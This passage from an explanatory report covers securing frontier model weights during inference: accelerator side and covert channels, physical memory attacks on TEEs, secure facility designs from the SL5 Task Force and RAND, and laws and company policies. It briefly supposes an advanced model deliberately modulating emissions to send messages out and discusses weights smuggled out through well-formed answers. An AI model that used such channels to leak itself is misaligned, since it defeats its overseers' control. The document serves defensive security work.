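*CloakLM* (2026) proposes hiding how a model is laid out in an accelerator's memory, which could slow down a thief trying to reconstruct the model from a memory dump alone. The serving software still has to find each weight, though, so a thief who controls that software can probably recover the layout.

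### Side channels on accelerators and their links

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals something about the data a machine is processing. Many published side channels on accelerators reveal users' activity. *PAGE404* (2026) describes two on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and an accelerator. One customer's program could estimate how many tokens another customer's language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. An earlier flaw, which Sorensen and Khlaaf named LeftoverLocals in 2024, let one program read a chatbot's answers from data left in a GPU's local memory. Neither attack revealed the model's weights.

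Timing can also reveal a model's architecture, because larger grids of weights take longer to multiply. *Leaky DNN*, a study from before the current generation of language models, inferred a neural network's structure from the way a GPU switched between programs. Knowing the architecture saves a thief some guesswork, but it is worth much less than the weights. Timing reveals little about the weights, since a multiplication takes almost the same time whatever the numbers are. In a mixture-of-experts model, timing may show which experts are in use, but that depends mostly on the prompts.

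A compromised program can also leak weights deliberately. In a covert channel, it varies its behaviour so that another program on the same hardware can detect a message. *PAGE404* reports a covert channel of 8,100 bits per second, with 4% errors, between customers on separate partitions of one GPU. Ignoring the errors, a terabyte of weights would take

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{8{,}100}\approx 9.9\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds}\approx 31\ \text{years}.$$

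A copy compressed to half a bit per weight would take about two years to send, while a 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds. Renting whole machines avoids the problem because no other customer's program is on the machine to receive the message. Renting whole GPUs may not be enough, since *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns separate GPUs that share a host's memory.

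NVIDIA turns off the accelerator's performance counters in confidential mode to make side-channel attacks harder, according to its slides, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*.

The links between accelerators carry mostly intermediate results, but someone with physical access who recorded each layer's inputs and outputs could train a much closer imitation of the model than they could from its text alone. This would be possible on the H100, whose links are unencrypted. Blackwell's encrypted links should prevent it within a server, but not on connections to other servers unless the operator encrypts those too.

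### Do physical attacks count?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are meant to stop. Intel stated that TEE.fail didn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. After WireTap, Intel advised running servers in secure physical environments, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that threat models for confidential computing have always left out physical attacks.

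The exclusion is hard to reconcile with how some companies describe the technology. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, list "someone with physical access" among the people who could read an ordinary server's memory, then write that confidential computing "closes this gap". The four attacks show that the gap remains, at least for the host's memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues answer the vendors by listing ways an attacker could get brief physical access. A rogue technician or contractor could install the device, or someone could plant it while the server was in transit. A government could also compel a company to let its agents in. After installation, the attack runs through software, so the attacker needs physical access only once.

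The vendors' position is reasonable for a developer that trusts the cloud company as a whole but worries about remote intruders or an administrator in another city. Neither can install an interposer, and the TEE still makes their work much harder. But attackers in RAND's top two levels can recruit technicians or tamper with deliveries, and a state can give orders to a company on its own territory. Against them, current TEEs provide much weaker protection than the phrase "even from the cloud provider" suggests.

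### Better memory encryption

Software can't add freshness to existing servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes some of a processor's built-in instructions, can't alter the memory encryption. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Even after a manufacturer releases a suitable processor, a developer would have to stop the KMS from accepting older ones, or a thief could use an old machine.

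Decrypting weights inside the accelerator avoids much of this problem, because the host's memory never holds them in plaintext. In their draft security standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask for this and for encrypted links between accelerators. They warn that chip makers take years to develop such features, so AI companies have to request them early.

### Proof of location

A quicker remedy is for the KMS to check whose machine is requesting the key. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, uses the unique identifier that each processor's attestation already contains. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the verifier checks that the certificate matches the attestation. A thief can copy the certificate to a machine at home, but it won't match the identifier in that machine's attestation.

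Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD can give registered cloud companies their own attestation keys. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds evidence from a security chip in the data centre. An alliance with the same name keeps a shared register of machines whose location its members have checked, sometimes in person.

TEE Anchor adds about 5 milliseconds to a check, and reading the security chip takes around half a second. Both delays are negligible for a server that takes minutes to load weights.

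The main weakness is that the certificate usually comes from the operator. Sakurai's threat model assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for preventing bad management and tampered deliveries. That suits a customer who trusts a large cloud company but fears impostors. The company's certificate adds little for a developer who wants protection from the company itself.

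The developer could instead inspect the machines and sign the certificates itself. At ten minutes per host, inspecting the 37,000 hosts in the earlier estimate would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly three years' work for one person. A large company could afford that. But an inspection shows only that nobody had tampered with a host by that day, and technicians will open many of the hosts later.

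### Sealed machines

A tamper-detecting enclosure could protect a server between inspections. If someone opened it, a sensor would erase the server's keys and cut the power. This approach suits serving machines fairly well because they hold nothing irreplaceable, so a false alarm would require only an inspection and a few minutes of loading. After an alarm, the KMS would have to withhold keys from the machine until someone the developer trusted had examined it. Otherwise, a technician could fit an interposer and restart the machine. Frequent repairs would make these examinations a regular expense.

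Protecting the chips themselves is harder. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the accelerator's computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted, but add that commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips are made for embedded equipment and are not data-centre accelerators. They suggest that manufacturers can sell such protection when customers ask for it, though a large accelerator that needs heavy cooling would be harder to seal.

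Until such accelerators exist, a developer has to rely mostly on guarded sites. In a rented building, the guards work for the cloud company or its landlord, so the developer would need its own staff present whenever anyone opened a server that could obtain the key.

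## What would a facility built to protect served weights look like?

A developer that doesn't want to depend on a landlord's guards can build its own facility and also decide what the machines inside can do. Two plans published in 2026 are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, though neither is suitable for a public chat service. In March, the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, published its draft standard for isolated company networks. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built facilities that only run finished models.

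### An isolated network with weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They also assume the developer is close to automating its own research, so its best models are more valuable for that research than for serving customers. The draft therefore covers training and internal use. Requests come from the developer's own staff and AI agents, and no part of the network is open to the public.

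The network has no connection to any outside network, but it can include several data centres and offices. Offices matter because hardly any leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside the machines, Thiergart said in the 2025 talk. Each link between sites needs two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether even this is enough against a state.

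The readable weights stay in weight enclaves, which are separate groups of machines within the isolated network. These are much larger than the enclaves in earlier sections, which were protected areas inside a chip. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, though the draft doesn't specify whether it needs its own rack, room or building. Nobody can open an interactive programming session inside a weight enclave. Researchers who want to try new code run it elsewhere on the isolated network and call the model from there.

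This would remove much of the exposure that research creates. It would be hardest on people who study a model's internal workings, because they would have to get every new version of their code tested and signed before running it.

The building follows American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with double-door entrances, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Computers give off faint signals that a skilled agency can interpret, and Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary them deliberately to send messages. The racks in weight enclaves therefore need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

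Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. If a site needs someone on duty around the clock, one such pair takes more than eight full-time employees:

$$\frac{2\times168\ \text{hours a week}}{40}=8.4.$$

These clearances are the company's own. Thiergart considers the American government's process too slow for AI companies, where many technical staff aren't US citizens. But a company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft lists this as an open question.

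### One request through a weight enclave

Suppose a researcher asks a protected model to plan an experiment and attaches 20,000 tokens of notes. Any material from outside the company must first go through a physically separate staging area, where software checks it for content designed to manipulate a model. People then review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no current detector is good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker. The notes take up 80 KB at four bytes per token but, as in Redwood Research's plan, don't count towards the data limit.

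The model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 2,000-token plan. Software inside the enclave removes the reasoning, so only the plan's 8 KB leaves and counts against the limit, instead of the full 128 KB. A less capable model outside the enclave can then turn the plan into code and run the experiment. The code and its results may fill many gigabytes, but they never have to cross the enclave's boundary.

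Hardware on the outgoing link enforces the limit, but the draft doesn't set a figure. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that copying a model with 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits per second would take over three years. At that speed, a link can carry 54 MB a day:

| | At 5 kilobits per second |
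|---|---|
| Plans sent per day, reasoning removed | 6,750 |
| Plans sent per day, reasoning included | About 420 |
| Time to copy the trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight | 51 years |
| Time to copy it at half a bit per weight | 3.2 years |

A company with a few thousand researchers could perhaps manage with 6,750 answers a day, but a public service would need far more. The 100-replica site in the earlier estimate sends out about 24 GB of text a day, roughly 440 times as much as those answers would contain.

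Anything too big for the link has to leave on encrypted physical media. This is a minor inconvenience for inference, because a new model requires only one delivery to each enclave. Training a model across several sites would be much harder, because the sites normally exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers might carry the updates once a day for some kinds of training.

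The limit does little for the developer's research secrets, which Thiergart says can be a couple of lines of code.

### What the draft requires of accelerators

The draft treats the accelerator as a secure machine inside an untrusted host. The accelerator would block the host's access to its memory whenever it holds plaintext, as Huawei's GuardAIn prototype does. It also needs an identity fixed during manufacture and its own key storage, in addition to the encrypted links and tamper protection mentioned in the previous section. A buyer would test a sample of the chips before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware.

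NVIDIA's Blackwell chips meet some of these requirements, including encrypted links within a server. But their memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor, and the physical attacks in the previous section defeat that kind of environment. The draft requires the accelerator to control its own isolation, so that even an administrator with full control of the host can't override it.

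Even if each small operation that an accelerator performs, such as copying a block of memory, is properly signed and harmless on its own, a hostile host might be able to arrange these operations in an order that moves the weights somewhere the host can read. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current products have no defence against it.

The draft describes two possible remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept only an approved sequence of operations, as GuardAIn does. Or the developer could combine many operations into one larger program and verify that this program can't leak anything. The second remedy needs no help from the chip maker, but it would add work for the developer's engineers, who already spend much of their time rewriting this code to make it faster. The draft also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be on sale in time.

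### RAND's inference data centre

The SL5 draft puts everything an AI company does inside a secure facility, while RAND's researchers include only what is needed to answer requests with a finished model.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe how they arrived at such a design. Comer works at RAND, and the paper's design choices closely match the constraints in the August report. They first listed the losses they wanted to prevent and the steps in a data centre's work. Then they aggressively cut unnecessary steps and features, worked out what each remaining part had to do, and repeated the process. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, few physical deliveries and hardly any staff on site. Service would be intermittent, so users would have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose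 data centre has "limited upside".

RAND's design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Nothing at the receiving end can produce light, so no software flaw can reverse the flow.

A request and its answer could pass through such a facility as follows:

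1. A computer on the user's side puts the request into a fixed format.
2. An inward diode carries it to the protected side. The receiver can't report a missing piece, so the sender includes extra data for repairing errors or sends everything twice.
3. A small checking program accepts the message only if it fits the format, then passes the text to the model.
4. A second checking program inspects the answer's format and length, and an outward diode carries it to the user's side.

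An intruder inside can't send weights out through the inward diode, and someone who takes over the receiving end of the outward diode can't use it to send commands in. Remote login needs traffic both ways, so it is impossible over either link alone. But together the two diodes do carry traffic both ways, so a malicious request can enter through one and stolen data can leave through the other, disguised as an answer. The outward link therefore needs a low rate limit, as a weight enclave does.

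Formal verification would make the checking programs more trustworthy. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that it always does so. For a checker *f* with a set of permitted formats *F* and a maximum length *L*, they would prove that

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad f(x)\in F\ \text{ and }\ |f(x)|\le L.$$

Testing can't establish this, since even a 1,000-byte message has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The proof doesn't rule out weights hidden in the wording of a well-formed answer, which would satisfy both conditions, so the facility would still benefit from replaying a sample of answers.

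Such proofs are practical for small programs but take far too much work for something the size of Linux. That is a good reason to use equipment with as few features as possible, as RAND emphasizes, and to reserve formal methods for the parts that most need them.

| | SL5 Task Force's draft | RAND's facility |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | None to outside networks; a capped link from each weight enclave to the company's isolated network | Limited, through one-way links |
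| Code changes | Tested and signed code in enclaves; faster changes elsewhere on the network | Fixed software |
| Staff access | Highly vetted staff, in pairs | Restricted; Comer and Young choose a minimal presence |
| Hardware | Shielded racks and accelerators with features not yet available | Minimal, purpose-built equipment using proven technology |
| Intended users | The developer's own staff and AI agents | National-security and emergency services, and pilot projects |
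| Readiness | A first draft, aimed at 2028 or 2029 | Ready for detailed design and prototypes |

RAND says such facilities can be built today. This seems credible for the building and for the diodes, which are simple devices, but it is less certain for the whole facility, since RAND's next steps are detailed design and prototyping. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed to work on. Confidential computing came fourth, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth and formal verification ninth. But a facility with good enough walls and guards may not need chips that resist physical attack.

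The SL5 Task Force is also building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme.

### What the protection costs

Many of the most profitable uses of a model would be impossible or very awkward at such a site. An agent couldn't browse the web from inside, and one that needed 50 exchanges with an outside system might have to wait for each of them. A site like RAND's is better suited to work that arrives in batches, such as analysing a collection of intelligence reports overnight. RAND also recommends its design for emergency response, which is surprising if the service is as slow and intermittent as Comer and Young suggest. The design may appeal because an enemy would find it hard to tamper with the answers during a crisis.

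A facility with fixed software would give up later improvements, such as the 100-fold speed-up of one DeepSeek model in 26 days. It would also receive security patches slowly. An isolated site needs fewer patches because fewer people can reach its flaws, but anyone who can send a request can still reach the serving engine. Comer and Young's approach makes most sense if the engine is small enough to check thoroughly before installation.

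Having few customers raises the cost of each answer. The replica from earlier sections has eight accelerators and can produce 50,000 tokens a second. At the rent used in the comparison of sites, $2 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost about 9 cents if the replica is always busy and $4.44 if it is busy only 2% of the time. Neither figure includes the cost of guards.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and expects them to need government support. That is comparable to the cost of building an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre, which is about $38 billion. He recommends starting with small pilot sites that support inference but not the main phase of training. These could test the technology and train staff while doing sensitive work for government agencies.

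The organisational restrictions may be harder to bear than the cost of the building. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting research secrets against highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and separate supply chains. A company that adopted these measures alone would probably fall behind its competitors. Nevo gives this as one reason the market won't produce such security by itself.

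### Reserving secure sites for the most dangerous models

A developer could keep only its most dangerous model in one or two secure facilities and offer older or weaker models through ordinary clouds. In the earlier fleet estimate, 40 trillion tokens a day needed 37,000 hosts. If only 1% of that traffic required the most dangerous model, about 370 hosts would be enough to serve it. At ten minutes per host, one person could inspect them all in less than two weeks, compared with about three years for the whole fleet.

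*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another reason to keep a model in only a few places, which is that monitoring how people use it works only if it covers every running copy. The paper suggests keeping the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them and perhaps a few others. Under an international agreement, other parties would also need to be able to verify that the weights were secure there.

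This arrangement is easiest for models that the developer never planned to sell widely. If the SL5 draft is right that the strongest models will be most valuable for doing research, keeping them inside will cost less revenue than it would today. Otherwise, the developer has to hold back the product that customers want most. Ordinary customers might accept a model that is six months old, but many would switch to a competitor that sold its newest one.

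It would be safer to start each new model in the secure facility and move it to ordinary clouds only after testing. Nevo suggests using the pilot sites as "emergency" facilities for models whose dangerous abilities are discovered only after training, but by then the weights may have spent weeks on thousands of rented machines, where someone may already have copied them.

The developer also has to classify models by their weights instead of their product names. If a restricted product and a widely available one with stronger safeguards run on the same weights, a thief can steal the weights from the less secure service and remove the safeguards. Distillation can also pass dangerous abilities from a developer's best model to its cheaper ones, so each distilled model needs its own tests before the developer sends it to an ordinary cloud.

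## What do laws, standards and company commitments require of serving?

Developers that serve a secret model in Europe or California have legal duties concerning the security of its weights, but they mostly decide for themselves how strong the protection should be. Their own policies are more detailed than the California law, and they can change them at will. In late 2025, critics disputed whether Anthropic protected Claude's weights from the cloud companies that host them, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

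### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a very capable general-purpose model to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signing is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused. Georgetown University's research centre CSET called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

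A company that signs has to name the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then choose measures to match. An appendix lists the measures the Commission has in mind. The company should keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and restrict physical access to the data centre. For weights in use, it should apply confidential computing "as appropriate". The company may substitute other measures that achieve the same result.

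"As appropriate" is open to interpretation. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) narrows it a little by treating appropriate measures as often meaning at least the state of the art, unless the provider can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. A developer would struggle to justify leaving confidential mode off on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, where it can reduce throughput by only a few percent. A developer using Trainium chips or TPUs, whose support for confidential computing is unclear, would have a better justification.

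The duty still applies when the weights are on rented machines or customers' premises. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as covering models and their physical infrastructure throughout the model's lifecycle. It ends only when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. But the chapter binds the model's provider, so a cloud company that merely hosts someone else's model makes no commitment under the code about that model, even if it signed the code for its own models. If the cloud company won't let the developer inspect its servers, the Commission's main recourse under these rules is against the developer.

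Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

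Access to a model lets officials test what it can do, but doesn't show them who can get into the servers. The Commission will therefore probably learn most of what it knows about the security of weights from the developer's own documents. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the rules become enforceable later, in 2027, for models that were already on the market. The code's security commitment exempts any model weaker than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because stealing it would give a thief little that isn't already freely available.

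### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

The law sets no minimum level of security and requires no outside audit. A developer could comply by describing modest precautions and following them. Whether the duty covers a partner's cloud or a customer's server room therefore depends largely on what the developer wrote. The term "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means weights that the public can't download, which would include those of Claude and GPT, but a company might argue that it has released any model it sells.

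Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's maximum. The reporting duty is also narrower, because the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a spy agency had copied its flagship model's weights might have nothing to report under that heading until someone was hurt, whereas the EU code would require a report within five days.

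### The developers' own policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the seventh since the start of 2025. Anthropic documents its compliance with SB 53 separately, so breaking this policy wouldn't automatically break the law.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model that needed the ASL-3 safeguards if those safeguards were in place. Until February 2026, Anthropic was also committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The biggest change to the policy came that month, with version 3.0. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to do the second.

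Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ most on state attackers. For models that could stand in for rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which should withstand routine operations by leading state-backed organisations. For its own such models, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which isn't meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends about SL4, and adds that even its own chief executive shouldn't be able to get around the controls. Its own plan for these models includes ambitious security research but no date for reaching SL4.

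Anthropic also stopped defining future protection as a list of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It now wants developers to argue that particular kinds of attacker couldn't cause a catastrophe. This suits a field whose technology changes every few months, but an outsider can check a list much more easily than an argument, especially when the company redacts parts of it.

A designated officer carries out the policy and reviews major contracts, including those with deployment partners. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the weights are safe. Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only when the report covers models that can automate AI research and redacts important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, may also request a review. It hadn't done so for the August 2026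 report, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

If Anthropic falls short, staff can report it anonymously. The company must tell its board about any confirmed breach that endangers safety, and it "may" also tell the public. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a lapse that lasted 11 months under this system. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for traffic from about 50,000 outside contractors, and the same setting had switched off the logs that would have revealed the problem. That lapse didn't expose any weights, but a missing control on weights could go unnoticed in the same way.

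OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires a "High" standard of security for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. An internal safety group advises the leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's scale and recommends SL2 for models that could help significantly with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for those that could automate AI research. Both companies may have revised these documents since.

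| Instrument | Protection for weights in use | Reaches partner clouds and customers' premises? | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Measures matched to named attackers; confidential computing "as appropriate" | Yes, through the developer | The Commission's AI Office | Recall, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework describes | Depends on the framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
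| Anthropic, version 3.4 | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Anthropic says ASL-3 covers all its deployments | Its own officers; an outside firm for procedure | Internal correction, usually with later disclosure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" standard for highly capable models | Unclear | An internal group and a board committee | Leadership decides |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 to SL4, by capability | Unclear | Internal reviewers | Leadership decides |

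Google serves Gemini mostly from its own data centres, so its commitments depend less on other companies than Anthropic's do. In February 2026 a version of Claude for national security work ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic didn't monitor how customers used it.

### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a detailed challenge to Anthropic there. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) starts with the attackers that Anthropic said its ASL-3 standard would stop. Version 2.2 of the RSP, then in force, sorted them as follows.

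| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorists | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new methods of attack |
| Internal employees without access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated insiders", who have such access or can request it |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |

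Amazon, Google and Microsoft each host Claude and sell models of their own. Habryka imagined a senior executive at one of them ordering a corporate espionage team to take Claude's weights. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new Claude server to another machine. It would have practically unlimited physical access to the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had described what protecting weights in that situation would require, and Habryka thought ordinary data centres did little of it. If so, Anthropic wasn't protected against a type of attacker it had listed.

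Habryka infers from the number of cloud regions offering Claude that its weights are in many data centres. A list of regions is weak evidence of that, but the argument requires only one data centre at one of the three companies.

Two people from Anthropic answered in the comments. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky replied that the attack was outside the policy's scope because version 2.2 had excluded sophisticated insiders. He pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support his reading. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft.

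The dispute then turned to the word "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, and perhaps its contractors. On that reading, a cloud company's espionage team is an outside attacker, and Anthropic must be able to stop it. Version 2.2 defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which could cover anyone who can reach those servers. Habryka thought this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the security standard, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers would expect.

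Karnofsky had understood the term more narrowly, as people with authorised access to the weights, and said he didn't know why the policy was worded differently. He didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had such access. But this narrower reading weakens his first reply, because most data-centre staff would then be among the attackers Anthropic has to stop. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he wasn't familiar with all the details and it wasn't his decision.

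Another commenter defended the cloud providers, noting that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims about its Nitro system. Habryka answered that attackers with physical access to hardware had a long history of defeating such protections.

Later evidence partly supports Habryka. The memory attacks described earlier show that cheap equipment can defeat the protected areas in current Intel and AMD processors, though nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on the memory inside a Trainium chip or a TPU. A cloud company might not need to touch the hardware if it controls the key service or, as Amazon does with Nitro, the system that signs attestations.

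Habryka's reading also fits the text better. Version 2.2 listed "internal employees" as a separate group, and Anthropic's explanation of the new exclusion referred to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of stealing a model. "Employees" would be an odd word for the staff of three other corporations. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which suggests that it treated partners as separate organisations.

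Karnofsky is more convincing about how likely such a theft is. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. He imagined a company whose share price depends 30% on having the best model. If the theft raises its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and it has a 10% chance of getting caught, it breaks even when the loss *L* from getting caught satisfies

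$$0.10\times L = 0.30\times 0.10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=30\%\ \text{of its market value}.$$

A scandal might well cost less than that, but that comparison leaves out prison for the executives and the other customers who would move their data elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, so they would be damaging a company they partly own.

Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still counted corporate espionage among the threats ASL-3 should stop and excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it again defined as insiders with access to systems that process weights. The definition leaves unclear whether a cloud company's staff are insiders. Anthropic kept the exclusion in its August report and added that no leading AI developer, itself included, could currently stop sophisticated insiders and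 states with new methods of attack.

### Standards written for other data centres

No recognised standard fits AI serving well, although requiring partners to meet one could help a developer avoid arguments over wording. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared the needs of AI data centres with widely used security standards, including NIST's main catalogue of controls, the international standard ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a common form of audit for service companies. The foundation found much of their content still useful, but concluded that none was designed for AI training.

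Many of these standards assume that a security team can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves a network. In an AI cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators. It moves too fast for ordinary inspection, and there is often no suitable place to inspect it. The standards also don't treat weights as a special kind of critical data or provide a common vocabulary for reporting the theft of weights.

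The foundation studied only sites where one company owns everything and uses it to train models. It left inference and other forms of ownership to later work because they make the problem much more complicated. Its points about internal traffic and management networks also apply to serving, but its assumption of a single owner usually doesn't, and the Anthropic dispute is about that difference. Responding to an intrusion should be easier in a serving fleet, because an operator can shut down one suspect replica and send its customers to another, whereas stopping a training run can idle the whole cluster.

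*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on 21 experts and covers sites used for both training and serving. They found no security standard specific to AI data centres and recommend writing one in phases, beginning with current good practice and ending with protection against the most capable states. They don't cover deployment decisions, such as how many clouds a company uses, although each added cloud gives outsiders another way to reach the weights.

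A cloud company can pass every common audit without showing that its own administrators can't reach a customer's weights. The drafts published in 2026 only partly address this. NIST's draft covers serving but doesn't yet specify which measures are enough, and the SL5 Task Force's draft is for a developer's internal use.

### Should governments make strong security compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory rules is that competition discourages developers from spending on security. In the earlier comparison, two secure sites cost about two-thirds more than six ordinary ones. If only one developer paid this, it would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its commitments, saying that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A rule that applied to every leading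 developer would remove the advantage of spending less. IAPS adds that companies probably underinvest in security anyway, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

A detailed rule could also force companies to buy the wrong technology. By October 2025, researchers had broken the processor-based confidential computing that was on sale in the middle of that year, using less than $1,000 of equipment. If a government had required developers in mid-2025 to protect served weights with that technology, they might have had to keep paying for it while a regulator rewrote the rule, leaving less money for guards or better accelerators.

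Fixed compliance costs favour the largest clouds. If certification and extra security staff cost $20 million a year, a company with the 148,000 accelerators in the earlier fleet estimate would pay $135 per accelerator. A small cloud with 1,000 accelerators would pay $20,000 per accelerator, more than the $17,520 it could earn by renting one out all year at $2 an hour. Developers would have fewer hosts to choose from, and most of those left would be companies that compete with them. A rule requiring confidential computing on the accelerator might also favour NVIDIA's chips over Amazon's and Google's.

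Lawmakers could reduce both problems by specifying which attackers a developer must withstand and requiring independent teams to test the result, without prescribing a technology. They could also apply the rule only to models whose theft would be dangerous, so that a small cloud provider could still serve the rest. The EU code already does some of this, but it lets each developer choose which attackers to defend against. A regulator would also need staff able to judge a security test of a huge data centre, and such people could earn much more at the companies they inspect.

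Anthropic has proposed a milder law that would require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and tell the government soon after a serious incident. This would be cheap and wouldn't require any particular technology. It would make weak security easier to see but wouldn't forbid it. Governments would still learn of incidents that companies might otherwise not report. According to IAPS, OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

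Common rules might also resolve part of the dispute over cloud partners. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that companies under a credible shared safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft were under such a regime, a theft ordered by their executives would matter less for catastrophic risk, because the thief would have to follow the same safety rules as the victim. The regime would do nothing about a technician at one of those companies secretly working for a foreign government.
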